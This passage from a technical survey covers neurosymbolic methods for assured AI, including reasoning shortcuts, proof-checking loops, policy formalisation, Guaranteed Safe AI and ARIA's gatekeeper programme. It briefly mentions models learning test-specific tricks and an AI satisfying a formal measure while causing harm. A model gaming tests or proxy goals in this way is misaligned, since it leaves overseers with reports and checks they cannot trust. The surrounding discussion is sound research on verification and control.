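- **Bounds that tighten with time.** A program can examine combinations one by one and stop when the bounds are close enough. After it finds 0 + 1, the probability must be between 0.56 and 1. Ruling out 0 + 0, with a weight of 0.24, lowers the upper bound to 0.76. Ruling out 1 + 1 lowers it to 0.62.
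- **Sampling.** The system draws combinations at random according to the network's probabilities and uses them to estimate the gradient.
- **Learned approximations.** A method called A-NeSI trains further neural networks to imitate the calculation, so that later answers are quick.

A program that searches for bounds can save time by checking whether a partial combination already determines the answer. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) shows how to use a logic oracle, which performs this check, with DeepProbLog programs.

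Marra and colleagues note that an approximation that takes little computation may be good enough for training, while certifying outputs in use may require more. Such approximations can miss rare cases. Suppose the car should brake if there is at least a one-in-1,000 chance that someone is at the crossing. If the chance is exactly that, 100 random samples will all show an empty crossing about 90% of the time. Considering only the most likely case would also miss the person. A certified upper bound on the chance would still include the possibility that someone is there until the program had ruled it out.

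### Programs without gradients

The digit example shows why the symbolic part need not be differentiable. The rule X + Y applies only to whole numbers, so it has no gradient with respect to the digits. But training requires only the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to the network's outputs, which weighted model counting provides.

Marra and colleagues describe several other techniques. One uses Bayes' rule, as in the step from 0.8 to 0.90, and works with any program that can calculate or approximate the new probabilities. Another revises the network's symbols until they agree with the rules and the known answer, then uses the revised symbols as training labels. A third runs a solver on slightly different inputs and uses the differences between its solutions to estimate which way to adjust the network.

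ISED, a method from the University of Pennsylvania, needs only to run the program and record its output. Its name stands for infer, sample, estimate, descend. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, describe the steps:

1. The network gives probabilities for the symbols in an example, such as the digits and operators in a handwritten formula.
2. ISED draws sets of symbols from these probabilities, usually 100, and runs the program on each set.
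3. It groups the sets by the program's output and combines their probabilities to estimate how likely each output is.
4. It compares the estimate with the correct output and adjusts the network's weights.

If the formula is 1 + 2 and one sampled reading is 7 + 2, the program returns 9. Training then lowers the probability that the first symbol is a 7.

Accuracy depends strongly on the task. For adding two digits, ISED reached 80% and DeepProbLog 95%. For adding four digits, DeepProbLog exceeded its time limit, while ISED reached 94% and Scallop 80%. ISED also reached 97% on handwritten formulas, where A-NeSI reached only 3%, probably because its networks could not learn to imitate such a complicated program. For adding 16 digits, ISED reached only 8% even with 1,600 samples per example, while a sampling method designed for large numbers of inputs reached 84%.

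Because ISED treats the program as a black box, the program can be a call to a language model. In one test, the network listed the objects in a photograph and GPT-4 named the type of room. This combination was 31 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. However, using GPT-4 gives up much of the benefit of an explicit program for high assurance, because engineers cannot read and check GPT-4 as they can a rule for adding digits.

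### Comparisons with ordinary networks

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, examined whether ISED could help with assured AI. In *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ly, Richards and colleagues used ISED to classify aircraft in two collections of overhead images and compared it with standard neural networks. They chose ISED because differentiable frameworks can be slow and limited in performance.

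| Image collection | ISED | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 89.7% correct | 92.1% correct |
| MTARSI | 91.1% correct | 92.5% correct |

ISED made about 30% more errors on RarePlanes and 19% more on MTARSI. But its network predicts attributes of the aircraft, which a program then uses to determine the class, so an analyst can trace a wrong answer to the attribute that the network got wrong, such as the number of engines. Ly and colleagues also built software that generates the table of attributes and the model's design from a plain-language description.

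They conclude that ISED is promising for assured AI where transparent reasoning matters as well as performance. The results support the claim about transparency, but transparency only makes errors easier to diagnose, not less frequent, and both kinds of system misclassified roughly one aircraft in ten. The automatically generated tables also need checking, since they could have gaps and contradictions like those in ONCOCIN's chemotherapy rules.

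*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study involving some of the same researchers, compared Scallop with ordinary networks on a wider range of tasks. In each comparison, both systems used the same basic network to process images or sound. The table shows the most accurate Scallop version for each task. "Lost to attack" is the share of correct answers that small adversarial changes to the input turned into wrong ones.

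| Task | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, with rules | Lost to attack, ordinary network | Lost to attack, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.8% | 99% | 11% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.5% | 31% | 7% |
| Classify everyday objects and animals | 77.2% | 71.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 85.0% | 60% | 79% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 87.7% | 66% | 85% |

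The gain in the first row is large because the ordinary network had to learn addition from the examples, and some sums are very rare. For example, five random digits add up to 0 only once in 100,000 times. Scallop already had the rule for addition and only had to learn to read digits. With two digits, the ordinary network did almost as well as Scallop, at 98.4% compared with 98.6%. The rules also clearly helped on the counting task, which is a fairer test of robustness because both systems were accurate before the attack.

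For the everyday objects, the rules described each class by concepts such as "is transportation" and "has wheels". An aeroplane in flight may have its wheels folded away, so the network had to predict "has wheels" from a picture that showed none. The rules also did not make up for a shortage of data on this task. With 5% of the training images, the ordinary network was right 41% of the time and Scallop 30%. With the same reduction in data on the task of adding three digits, Scallop was right 92% of the time and the ordinary network 18%.

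A weak baseline may explain part of the advantage that Solko-Breslin and colleagues had earlier reported for their ISED system on the leaf task. With GPT-4 as the program, ISED was about 4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network, but that network was right only about 76% of the time. The ordinary network that Richards and colleagues trained on the same kind of leaf data was right 86% of the time.

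Rules helped most in these experiments when the network could recognize a few clear symbols and the answer could be calculated exactly from them. They gave much less protection against errors in recognizing the symbols, and detecting a pedestrian is more like that recognition step. When Richards and colleagues added fog, blur and other distortions to the images, Scallop lost 48% of its accuracy at adding five digits because the network misread the digits, even though the addition was still exact.

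## When learned symbols do not mean what the rules assume

In the addition task, a network that misreads a digit usually gets the sum wrong, so the error shows up in the answer. In other tasks, a network can misread every symbol and still get every answer right. Suppose a system receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and has to determine whether the digits differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. As in the addition task, the training labels give only the answer. The table compares the intended reading with that of a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

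| Images | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Answer from either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Same |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Different |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Different |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Same |

More examples would not correct the second network, because it would get those right too. It has learned a reasoning shortcut, meaning it satisfies its rules and gives right answers even though its internal symbols don't have their intended meanings.

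Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a driving example. A car learns from recordings that follow the rule

stop ↔ red light ∨ pedestrian

The labels record only whether the car should stop. A network that reports "red light" for every pedestrian therefore makes the car stop at all the right moments. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The new rule is correct, but the ambulance drives at people in an emergency because the network reports them as red lights.

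A proof would not reveal the mistake. The engineers could prove that the ambulance never drives on while "pedestrian" is true, but the network never reports "pedestrian" when a person is there. The shortcut would also mislead anyone investigating an ordinary stop, since the vehicle's records would show a red light on a road without traffic lights.

### Counting the possible shortcuts

Let g be the true symbols in an image, α(g) the symbols the network reports, and β the rule that turns symbols into an answer. The network has learned a shortcut if α(g) differs from g for at least one combination of symbols, and yet

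β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

Marconato and colleagues used this definition to count the possible shortcuts. Suppose the training data contain every combination and the network is flexible enough to learn any reading. It can then replace each combination with any other that gives the same answer. If n₁ combinations give the first answer, n₂ the second, and so on, the number of readings that fit the labels is

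n₁^n₁ × n₂^n₂ × …

In the XOR task, two combinations give each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit and 15 of them are shortcuts. Under the stop rule, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 readings. For BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images with 21 symbols, the same formula gives about 10⁹⁰³.

The count falls sharply if one network reads each image separately, because it must then read a 0 the same way wherever it appears. In the XOR task, the complete swap is the only misreading still possible. If the task is to decide whether three images contain an odd number of 1s, the swap is ruled out too, because it would turn three 0s into three 1s and change the answer. This design also rules out misreadings in addition, because two images of the same digit d must add up to 2d, which leaves only one possible reading of d.

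The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem for tasks where the count of shortcuts is zero. In these tasks, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended symbols, provided that hedging between symbols that lead to different answers never improves the fit. DeepProbLog and semantic loss meet this condition.

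Real networks fit imperfectly, which weakens the guarantee. Wang and colleagues showed that, for a network that reads k images separately, the error rate on symbols is at most a multiple of the k-th root of the error rate on answers. With two images and one wrong answer in 10,000, the limit is around one wrong symbol in 100. This is a worst case, but it means that a very low error rate on answers supports only a much weaker claim about symbols.

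Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. The program countrss uses the rules and the combinations in the data to estimate how many exist. It comes with rsbench, a collection of test tasks for studying shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a procedure that checks whether any exist, and traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of "red light" and "pedestrian". In the worst case, this check is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

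### How often networks learn them

A system may not learn a shortcut even when one exists. Marconato and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of system (DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks) on data with every combination of symbols, until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each. Every run learned a shortcut on the task with three binary digits, as did between 83% and 100% of runs on the addition of two digits. When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, no run learned a shortcut.

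Gaps in the data can bring the shortcuts back. In another test, the networks processed digits separately but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all the even pairs right. For example, it calculates 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. Logic Tensor Networks achieved an F1 score of 98.1 for the sums and 0.3 for the digits. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false reports.)

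The same researchers then used DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, where a system has to choose among actions such as stopping or turning left.

| Training | F1 score, actions | F1 score, symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels and rules | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with a penalty for overusing a few symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels, rules and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Symbol labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

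An engineer who compared only the action scores would choose one of the first two systems, which have the worst symbols. Even direct training on symbols reached only about 60, so shortcuts do not explain every wrong symbol. Some labels were also poor, especially those for left turns. The 21-point gap between the first and third rows better indicates the harm done by training without symbol labels.

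### Remedies and their price

The counts below compare how much different remedies achieve for the stop rule. They follow from the same reasoning as before, and again assume a flexible network and data that include every combination.

| Remedy | Readings that still fit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | None |
| Require a second network to redraw the image from the symbols | 6 | More computation, and street scenes are hard to redraw |
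| Train on ambulance emergencies as well | 4 | Recordings of emergencies, with and without pedestrians |
| Label both symbols in every combination | 1 | People to label the images |

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. Concept bottleneck models depend on such labels. A network first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, and a second stage calculates the answer from those concepts alone. But labelling every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 21 yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations. If the second stage is also learned, it may combine the right concepts by a wrong rule, even when the concepts are labelled.

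*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each symbol, called prototypes. The network learns to assign each image to the symbol whose prototypes it most resembles. The method considerably improved the learned symbols on several rsbench tasks, including BDD-OIA. Even so, Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, including prototypes and direct labels, and none removed every shortcut.

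Training on several tasks at once can also separate the symbols. In a small test with three pairs of digits, networks trained only on sums scored about 0 for the digits, those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98. The ambulance recordings would have a similar effect for the car. In an emergency, only a pedestrian requires the vehicle to stop, so all four remaining readings recognise pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is also present, which never affects the decision to stop.

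Redrawing the image prevents a network from merging two symbols into one, because the second network would lack the information to choose which to draw. It does not prevent a swap, because the second network can learn the same swap. In the test with even and odd pairs, this remedy alone left the digit scores at 0.1 or lower. A person can easily repair a clean swap afterwards by checking a few examples and exchanging the names, but cannot repair a merged symbol this way.

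People can also correct individual symbols while the system is in use. Marra and colleagues note that such corrections can immediately improve the answer and then serve as training data. This could work for a doctor who reviews a scan, but nobody can correct the car's symbols in the three seconds before it reaches the crossing.

### Doubt, and the dispute over independence

If shortcuts remain, the network should at least be uncertain about the symbols they affect. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains an ensemble, usually of five to ten networks, and rewards them for interpreting the inputs differently while still fitting the labels. One network may report pedestrians as red lights while another reports red lights as pedestrians. Their averaged prediction is then uncertain about both symbols but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. This uncertainty can make an ambulance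 stop, and it shows engineers which symbols most need labels, but it doesn't correct any symbol.

A single network often cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the two images in the XOR task show a 1 and a 0. The labels fit both the intended reading (1, 0) and the swapped reading (0, 1), so an ideal network would give each reading a probability of 0.5 and give a probability of 1 to the digits being different. Many systems, however, treat the symbols as independent, as in the addition task, because this requires less computation. Such a network can represent the uncertainty only by giving each image a 0.5 probability of being a 1. All four combinations then have a probability of 0.25, and the probability that the digits differ drops to 0.5. Training penalises this, so it pushes the network towards giving one of the two readings a probability of 1, and that reading may be the wrong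 one.

According to Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that the independence assumption has this effect for most rules. Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice and that the result applies only to systems that assume it. Some methods represent direct links between symbols. In the XOR example, a DeepProbLog programmer could instead make both digits depend on a shared variable, true with probability 0.5, that represents whether the network has swapped them.

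The reply is right about what the languages can express, but the proof still applies to many systems as people build them. Removing the assumption also takes more computation. One alternative, NeSyDM, fills in the symbols step by step, so later symbols can depend on earlier ones. It matched or outperformed BEARS in tests of calibration and of symbol accuracy under distribution shift. But even a network that represents its uncertainty perfectly cannot determine which reading is right if the labels fit both.

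### Symbols from pretrained models

A large model trained on images and text has already learned what "pedestrian" means, so it does not have to infer the meaning from whether a car stopped. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) describes VLC, a system in which such a vision-language model recognises the concepts and a fixed program calculates the answer. VLC remained competitive on every dataset when the images changed but the rules did not. Two systems that left part of the reasoning to opaque components were less consistent.

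Engineers still have to check the symbols from such a model. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that vision-language models can fail to identify basic visual concepts. They also describe "symbol hallucinations", in which a language model writes both the symbols and the program, and invents badly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers. Researchers do not yet know whether these large models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

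Vision language models also take other kinds of shortcut. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the images from questions about them. On three of the 13 tasks, the scores of three models barely changed. Google's Gemma4-31B answered every question correctly without an image on one multiple-choice test with five options and a fixed layout, so a high score on such a test is not evidence that the model recognised anything.

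### The label that kept changing

A symbol can also fail by changing from moment to moment, as happened before the Uber crash in Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software predicted an object's path from both its class and its earlier positions. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow a lane, and treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

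Each change of class therefore erased the evidence that the woman with the bicycle was moving across the road. The software alternately predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, more than four seconds after the sensors had first detected her. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay built in because of false alarms.

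The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The software fault mattered because it left the car dependent on her. The path predictor treated each new label as a new object, while the classifier changed labels whenever its best guess changed. A contract between the two components could have required the predictor to keep an object's history when its label changed. The recorded positions would then have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane, even if the software never identified it as a person.

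## Neural systems that propose and formal tools that check

Engineers could ask a language model to write a path predictor that meets such a contract, together with a proof that it does. They would not have to trust the model, because a small program can check the proof. The work proceeds in a loop:

1. The engineers write the requirement as a formal statement, which the model cannot change.
2. The model proposes a candidate, such as a program with a proof.
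3. A checker accepts the candidate or rejects it with a reason, such as a step that does not follow or a counterexample in which the program breaks the requirement.
4. The model revises the candidate and tries again.

If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, a bad candidate only wastes time. The loop of proposing and checking may still run forever without finding a valid proof. The approach is useful because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people have to understand those lines and not the model or even the proof.

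### Learned certificates

The candidate can also be a certificate, a formula that implies safety if it meets certain conditions. Suppose a car travelling at up to 10 m/s starts braking at 5 m/s² when it is 15 metres from the crossing. A barrier function B assigns a number to each distance d and speed v. It must be at most 0 wherever the car may start, be above 0 wherever the car has passed the edge of the crossing, and never rise while the car brakes. If B meets these conditions, it stays at or below 0, so the car never passes the edge.

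| Proposal | Solver's answer |
|---|---|
| B = v − d | Rejected: at 10 m/s, B rises by 5 per second |
| B = 2v − d | Rejected: at 10 m/s and 15 metres, B starts at 5 |
| B = v²/10 − d | Accepted: B starts at −5 or lower and stays constant during braking |

The counterexamples show why B cannot be linear in v. If B = a·v − d, then a must be at least 2 to keep B from rising at top speed, but at most 1.5 to keep B from starting above 0.

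If a machine is too complicated for anyone to guess the formula, engineers can train a neural network to act as B and add each counterexample to its training data. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid, where proving stability directly may be infeasible. Engineers could instead train a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. A function with these properties would show that the grid settles down after a disturbance.

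Ammann, who directs a British research programme on such methods, says that checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. But when the certificate is a network, checking it means verifying that network over a whole range of states, which limits how large the network can be. The result also depends on the model of the machine. For example, on a surface that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the accepted B would rise by 6 per second at 10 m/s.

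### Proofs in mathematics and software

Mathematics suits this loop well. AlphaProof uses it, with Lean as the checker. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lean can check the argument, but a mathematician still has to check that the definitions and the final statement in Lean match the conjecture. That is manageable because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely.

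Some software has an equally clear requirement. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and to prove that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Theorem, another company, worked with Anthropic to verify open-source software running on a particular type of processor. One kind of property they covered is that decoding encoded data gives back the original.

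Earlier projects usually verified less of the software that people actually ran. For Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services, developers proved properties of a reference version and then tested whether the production program behaved the same way. Full proofs were possible but took a lot of work, which grew steeply with the size of the program. Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

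Fonseca writes that AI models' superhuman ability to produce proofs has removed much of this barrier, although he expects the price to rise when AI companies stop subsidising it. Proofs also give a model better feedback than ordinary tests, because a model trained to pass tests can learn tricks that work only on those tests. A proof is much harder to cheat because it has to cover every case, as Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

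### From ordinary language to logic

Most requirements start out as ordinary sentences. An airline policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether this includes people who took the flight anyway. An engineer could formalize either reading, and a solver would enforce either one perfectly. In the El Español interview *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico*, Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at AWS, said that defining what to prove is by far the hardest part of the work.

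Language models can draft the rules, but measurements of their accuracy vary widely. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) reports that 92% of translations from 16 sources of AI safety policies were strictly correct. The translations were judged by another language model, which might misread a sentence in the same way as the translator. Even at 92% accuracy, a policy with 20 rules would be entirely correct only 19% of the time if errors were independent. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) reports much worse results for sentences that restrict access to a company's documents. In one group of 13 sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 formalised 12, and the audit rated 11 of those unsound.

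*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) measured the accuracy of final decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into logic once. One of four smaller models then extracted the facts from each question, and a solver applied the rules. The table compares this method with giving the same four models the policy as text.

| Decision | Policy as text | Policy as logic |
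|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% correct | 61–100% correct |
| Income tax | 0–7% | 31% |
| Basketball player transfers under salary rules | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Whether workplace conduct breaks a policy | 95–96% | 93–97% |

All four models scored exactly 31% on tax. They used the same translated rules, so gaps in the translation probably caused many of the errors, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. Logic brought no clear benefit for workplace conduct. The difficult step there is judging whether a vague term such as "unsafe" applies, and the solver receives that judgement as a fact.

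Comparing several translations can expose ambiguity, but may miss some of its effects. *FCP* (2026) describes a system that compares separate formal readings of each requirement and asks whoever wrote it about ambiguous phrases. In its tests, the answer to one question also changed the meaning of another requirement, which the system had not flagged, so it issued three false certificates. A repair removed them but also held back 12 of the 87 correct certificates, and a later version held back only three. The researchers designed the repair after seeing the failure, so new tasks would be a fairer test. In another task, a program with a planted bug could lose data it had supposedly saved, yet it met every requirement under both readings, which shows that agreement between translations is weak evidence if they have the same omission.

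A program can check some features of a translation from English into formal rules without interpreting the original sentence. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a conventional program rejects rules that contradict each other or have no effect, while a language model judges whether the meaning is right. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a step in which a model translates the rules back into English without access to the original sentence. Differences between the two English sentences may reveal a mistake.

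People can also judge rules by their consequences. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that works out which requests a cloud access policy allows and describes them in readable form. When people reviewed changes to such policies, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. This is some of the most encouraging evidence on translation, because the tool helped the people who know what the policy is for.

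### AWS's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model divides the document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. The service then combines them, merging variables with similar meanings.
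2. The service looks for contradictions and unused variables. People can read the rules in structured English, test them and correct them.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If their translations differ in meaning, the service normally reports the answer as ambiguous.
4. An SMT solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the rules, contradicts them, or depends on facts that nobody has stated.

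In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough to visit a park in the low season. The low-season price is $37.50, and a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring it to $35.75, which is more than the senior has. However, visitors may pay part of the price with credits that cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, but with 15 of them the visit costs $35.34. The solver found this case, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

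AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's later *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* applies the figure only to unambiguous translations, which excludes many of the difficult cases.

An and colleagues report a similar figure, 99.4%, for what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100%, so they also report how many correct answers the service approved. In 1,689 decisions, it approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (15%) and 10 of the 558 others, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

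The agreement rule made the service more cautious. With a single translation, the service approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Three language models that all had to agree, without formal logic, approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Their approvals were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the full service, so logic made approvals only slightly more reliable in this test. The logic also produced explanations and counterexamples that people can check.

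Those tests used rules that nobody had corrected. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human revision raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrongful approvals from two to none. Only 18 of the answers used to test the revised rules should have been denied approval, so the true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as 15%. About two-thirds of the test cases were also available during the revision.

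All these figures come from AWS, and apparently no independent test of the service has been published. The nearest outside evidence is the study by Nair and colleagues, whose similar design did well on baggage fees and poorly on tax.

Approval also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a pupil who says he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may approve the claim.

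### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the loop from statements about policies to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

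For a self-driving car, the world model would include the vehicle, the road, the weather and other people's behaviour. Experts could write some parts, and the car's developers could learn others from data. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model could list everything the pedestrian might do. The verifier would then have to show that the car would be safe in each case. While driving, the car would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system with simpler requirements would take over if they did not.

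The guarantee has to allow for mistakes in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. The guarantee cannot be stronger than the evidence for the model, however good the proof is.

### A Bayesian limit on harm

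*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what software can guarantee when it does not know which theory of the world is right. The software starts with many candidate theories, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and judges each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

In simplified form, suppose the true theory started with probability p. Evidence that comes from the true theory rarely counts heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its probability therefore never falls below δ × p, however much evidence arrives. Whenever that is so,

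true risk of harm ≤ highest risk under any theory with probability at least δ × p

Suppose the car is about to pass a parked van, p is at least 0.1, and the engineers choose a δ of 0.01. The software must then consider every theory with a probability of at least 0.001.

| Theory | Probability | Risk if the car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is behind the van | 0.950 | 0% |
| An adult may step out | 0.048 | 1% |
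| A child is about to run out | 0.002 | 30% |

The average risk is about 0.1%, but the upper limit is 30%, so a cautious car would slow down. If new evidence reduced the probability of the child theory to below 0.001, the upper limit would fall to 1%. The guarantee can still fail with probability up to δ. If the engineers reduced δ to one in a billion, the software would have to consider theories with probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰, and one of them would probably rule out almost any action.

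The result assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, that the engineers know a lower limit for p, and that every theory gives a probability for the harm in question. The software must also calculate the probabilities correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact calculation is usually impractical, and suggest neural networks whose estimates improve with more computing. Such estimates provide less assurance than a limit that holds now, because an estimate that will eventually be right can still leave out the risk to the child behind the van.

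### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the doubt that anyone can build an adequate model of something as complicated as a city street. They say that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. But those models might not be good enough for a safety guarantee. An AI could succeed with predictions that are right 99% of the time and that no person can inspect, while a guarantee may need a model that people can check and that fails far less often. Developers can also gather evidence of safety without a detailed world model, as Waymo's crash record shows, but such evidence supports only more modest claims.

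Harm is also difficult to define. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need to predict what people do with the advice and decide which outcomes count as harm. A simpler measure may work until an AI optimises for it and finds ways to satisfy it while causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this is serious, but say that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal goal. The problem remains unsolved even if other approaches share it. Their better answer is to start with narrow requirements, for example that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens.

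Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative because they generally think engineers should guard a learned component instead of trying to rule out its faults. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that their verifier need not understand the AI, since checking each output may be enough, and that their design for a car includes monitors and a backup. In practice the two designs could be very similar, including in their dependence on learned perception.

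### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann has since taken over as director. The programme was originally meant to show that AI could do valuable work in critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

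ARIA has since narrowed the plan. In November 2025 it stopped a part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI, because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected, and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

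Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the funding goes to tools that help people examine them. This is easier in cybersecurity than in driving, because people designed the software and can state exactly what each instruction should do. Even there, the world model can omit something, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

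## What each method can explain

When a verified system fails, someone has to find out which assumption was wrong. The people who might ask why the car braked at the crossing need different answers. An engineer looking for a fault wants to know what to change. An assessor wants to know how the car will behave on approaches that nobody has recorded. Bloomfield and Rushby want her to understand the whole design of a critical component, and explanations of single decisions cannot give her that understanding. A safety driver has perhaps three seconds to decide whether to override the car, while an accident investigator may have months but only one event to study.

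Suppose a simplified car relies on its camera by day and its radar at night:

brake ↔ (day ∧ camera) ∨ (night ∧ radar)

Here "camera" and "radar" mean that the sensor reports a person. One night both sensors report a person, and the car brakes.

### Facts that guarantee the decision

In logic, the explanation is a derivation: it is night and the radar reports a person, so the rule requires braking. Formal (or abductive) explanations extend this idea to any classifier. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines one as a set of input facts that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The stop has two such explanations, {night, radar} and {camera, radar}. The second qualifies because the car brakes by day or night if both sensors report a person.

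To find a smaller set of inputs that still guarantees a neural network's output, engineers start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes. After each step, a verifier checks whether the guarantee still holds. Dropping several inputs at once requires checking them together. In the example, either "night" or "camera" can be dropped, but not both, because the radar report alone doesn't guarantee the output.

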